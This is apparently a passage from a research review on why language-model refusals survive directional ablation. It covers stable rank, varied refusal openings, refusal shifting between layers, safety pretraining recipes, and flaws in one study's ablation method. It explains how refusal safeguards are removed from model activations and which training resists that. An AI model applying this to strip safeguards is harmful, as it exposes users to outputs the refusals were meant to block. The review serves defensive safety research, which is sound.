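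The distance between the two averages can't show how many dimensions the separation involves, because two averages always differ along a single line. Any separation left after the edit could lie along one direction that the edit missed. The distance also doesn't track refusal. After the edit, the original Llama-2 had a distance of 83.3 and refused 20.7 per cent of the questions, while the retrained version had a smaller distance of 61.0 but refused 92.7 per cent.

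### Varied openings

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers more direct evidence on dimensions, from a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 chat model. It traces the model's refusal direction to the training signal from the first word of each refusal. When most refusals start alike, each example pushes the model's activations in much the same direction, so varying the openings makes the directions more varied.

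Labunets measures the variety with stable rank. For a set of changes whose strengths along perpendicular directions are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Four directions of equal strength give a stable rank of 4. Strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03, because nearly all of the change lies along one direction. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

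In controlled fine-tuning on synthetic data, varied openings could raise the stable rank of the training gradients and of the resulting changes in activations, and refusals became harder to ablate. This result supports the view that refusal is spread over several directions more directly than the others in this section, because it links the training change to stable rank, a measure of dimension, and to resistance to ablation. However, it comes from one small model, and a change in training might raise stable rank and strengthen refusal through separate mechanisms.

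The protection from extended refusals might come from their varied openings, and the ethical explanation might add nothing. Extended refusals open with an overview of the topic, so a refusal about email spoofing and one about shoplifting begin with different words. The original Llama-2 repeatedly began its refusals with "I cannot provide". A natural test would be to compare extended refusals with short ones whose openings vary equally.

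### Refusal that moves to another layer

Safety training can also move the refusal representation to a different layer while keeping it low-dimensional. According to Young, *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* by Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial safety training shifted the representation to an earlier layer in a 7-billion-parameter model without expanding it into more dimensions.

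Training without any safety purpose can have a similar effect. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position where the refusal direction appears. To restore safety in a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on medical data, the researchers settled on adding the original model's direction at the fine-tuned model's layer, so the old direction was still useful even though the layer had moved.

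Ablation as Arditi and colleagues defined it should still work after such a move, because it removes a freshly estimated direction at every layer. An edit that covers only some layers, like those of Young and of Hadetskyi and colleagues, could fail if refusal moves to a part of the network that the edit doesn't change. Lan and colleagues' finding therefore supports the explanations based on a faulty edit, or on directions that change between layers, over the one based on extra dimensions.

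### Safety built in during pretraining

The experiments so far add safety training to a finished chat model. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared recipes that start earlier. They used six published versions of SmolLM2-1.7B whose developers had varied the pretraining data:

- unfiltered data
- only data that a classifier rated safe
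- safe data plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational text
- the rewritten data plus tags that mark harmful content
- the rewritten data plus examples of refusals
- all of these together

Each version responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after one direction was removed. The version with all the components lost the fewest refusals. Adding either tags or refusals to the rewritten data also helped. The version with only rewritten data initially refused the most harmful prompts, but it lost many of those refusals after the removal, so a high initial refusal rate did not mean that refusals would survive ablation.

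Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal through the network, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. The first claim is an interpretation, since the study did not measure how the signal was distributed. The comparison also gives little support for the second, because none of the six versions was trained with refusals as its only safety data.

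A more serious problem is the direction they removed. As the paper describes it, they subtracted each group's mean from its activations, pooled the results, and took the direction of greatest variation. Subtracting the means removes the difference between them before the direction is chosen. Suppose the harmful prompts have activations $(5, 2)$ and $(5, -2)$ and the harmless ones $(-5, 2)$ and $(-5, -2)$. The mean difference is $(10, 0)$. After centring, both groups consist of the points $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, so the direction of greatest variation is $(0, 1)$, perpendicular to the mean difference.

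Removing the direction lowered refusal in several models, so it must have overlapped with something that contributes to refusal. But a model could resist this edit and still lose most of its refusals to ordinary difference-in-means ablation. Qwen3, for instance, lost no refusals in this study, although Hadetskyi and colleagues found Qwen3-8B highly susceptible to ablation. With only 50 harmful prompts per version, the margin of error for a rate near one half is about 14 points either way, so small differences between recipes could also be chance. The ordering of the recipes is suggestive, but it is little evidence of whether refusal would survive difference-in-means ablation.

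### Whether resistance to one edit means anything

The main objection to all of these defences is that each was tested against a narrow set of edits. Young cites Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), who found that under a stronger test, attacks succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time against several defences, compared with 99 per cent against an undefended model. Those defences were designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, so their failure doesn't show that training under ablation or extended refusals would fail too. But Young argues that defences built around the refusal direction still need testing against removal methods that don't estimate a direction.

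This objection is nearly decisive for anyone who wants to know whether a released model is safe, but it matters less for explaining why some refusals remain after ablation. If refusals survive this particular edit under one training recipe but not under its control, the recipe is a possible cause, even if some other edit would remove them.

### The recipes of recent releases

No one has shown that any of these recipes explains why a recently released model resists ablation. The experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Apart from the pretraining study, they either added a short round of fine-tuning to a model or examined one small model closely. The most resistant releases in Young's comparison are much larger, and their developers trained them in several stages.

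Young lists training that makes refusal survive ablation as one possible reason newer models might resist it. Young did not examine whether the developers of Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B or Olmo-3.1-32B ablated anything during training, lengthened the models' refusals or varied the refusals' openings.

The supervised training data for both OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, so including those prompts can't by itself explain why the newer model kept more refusals. The answers paired with the prompts might differ between the two releases, as might the later stages of training, but Young did not compare either.
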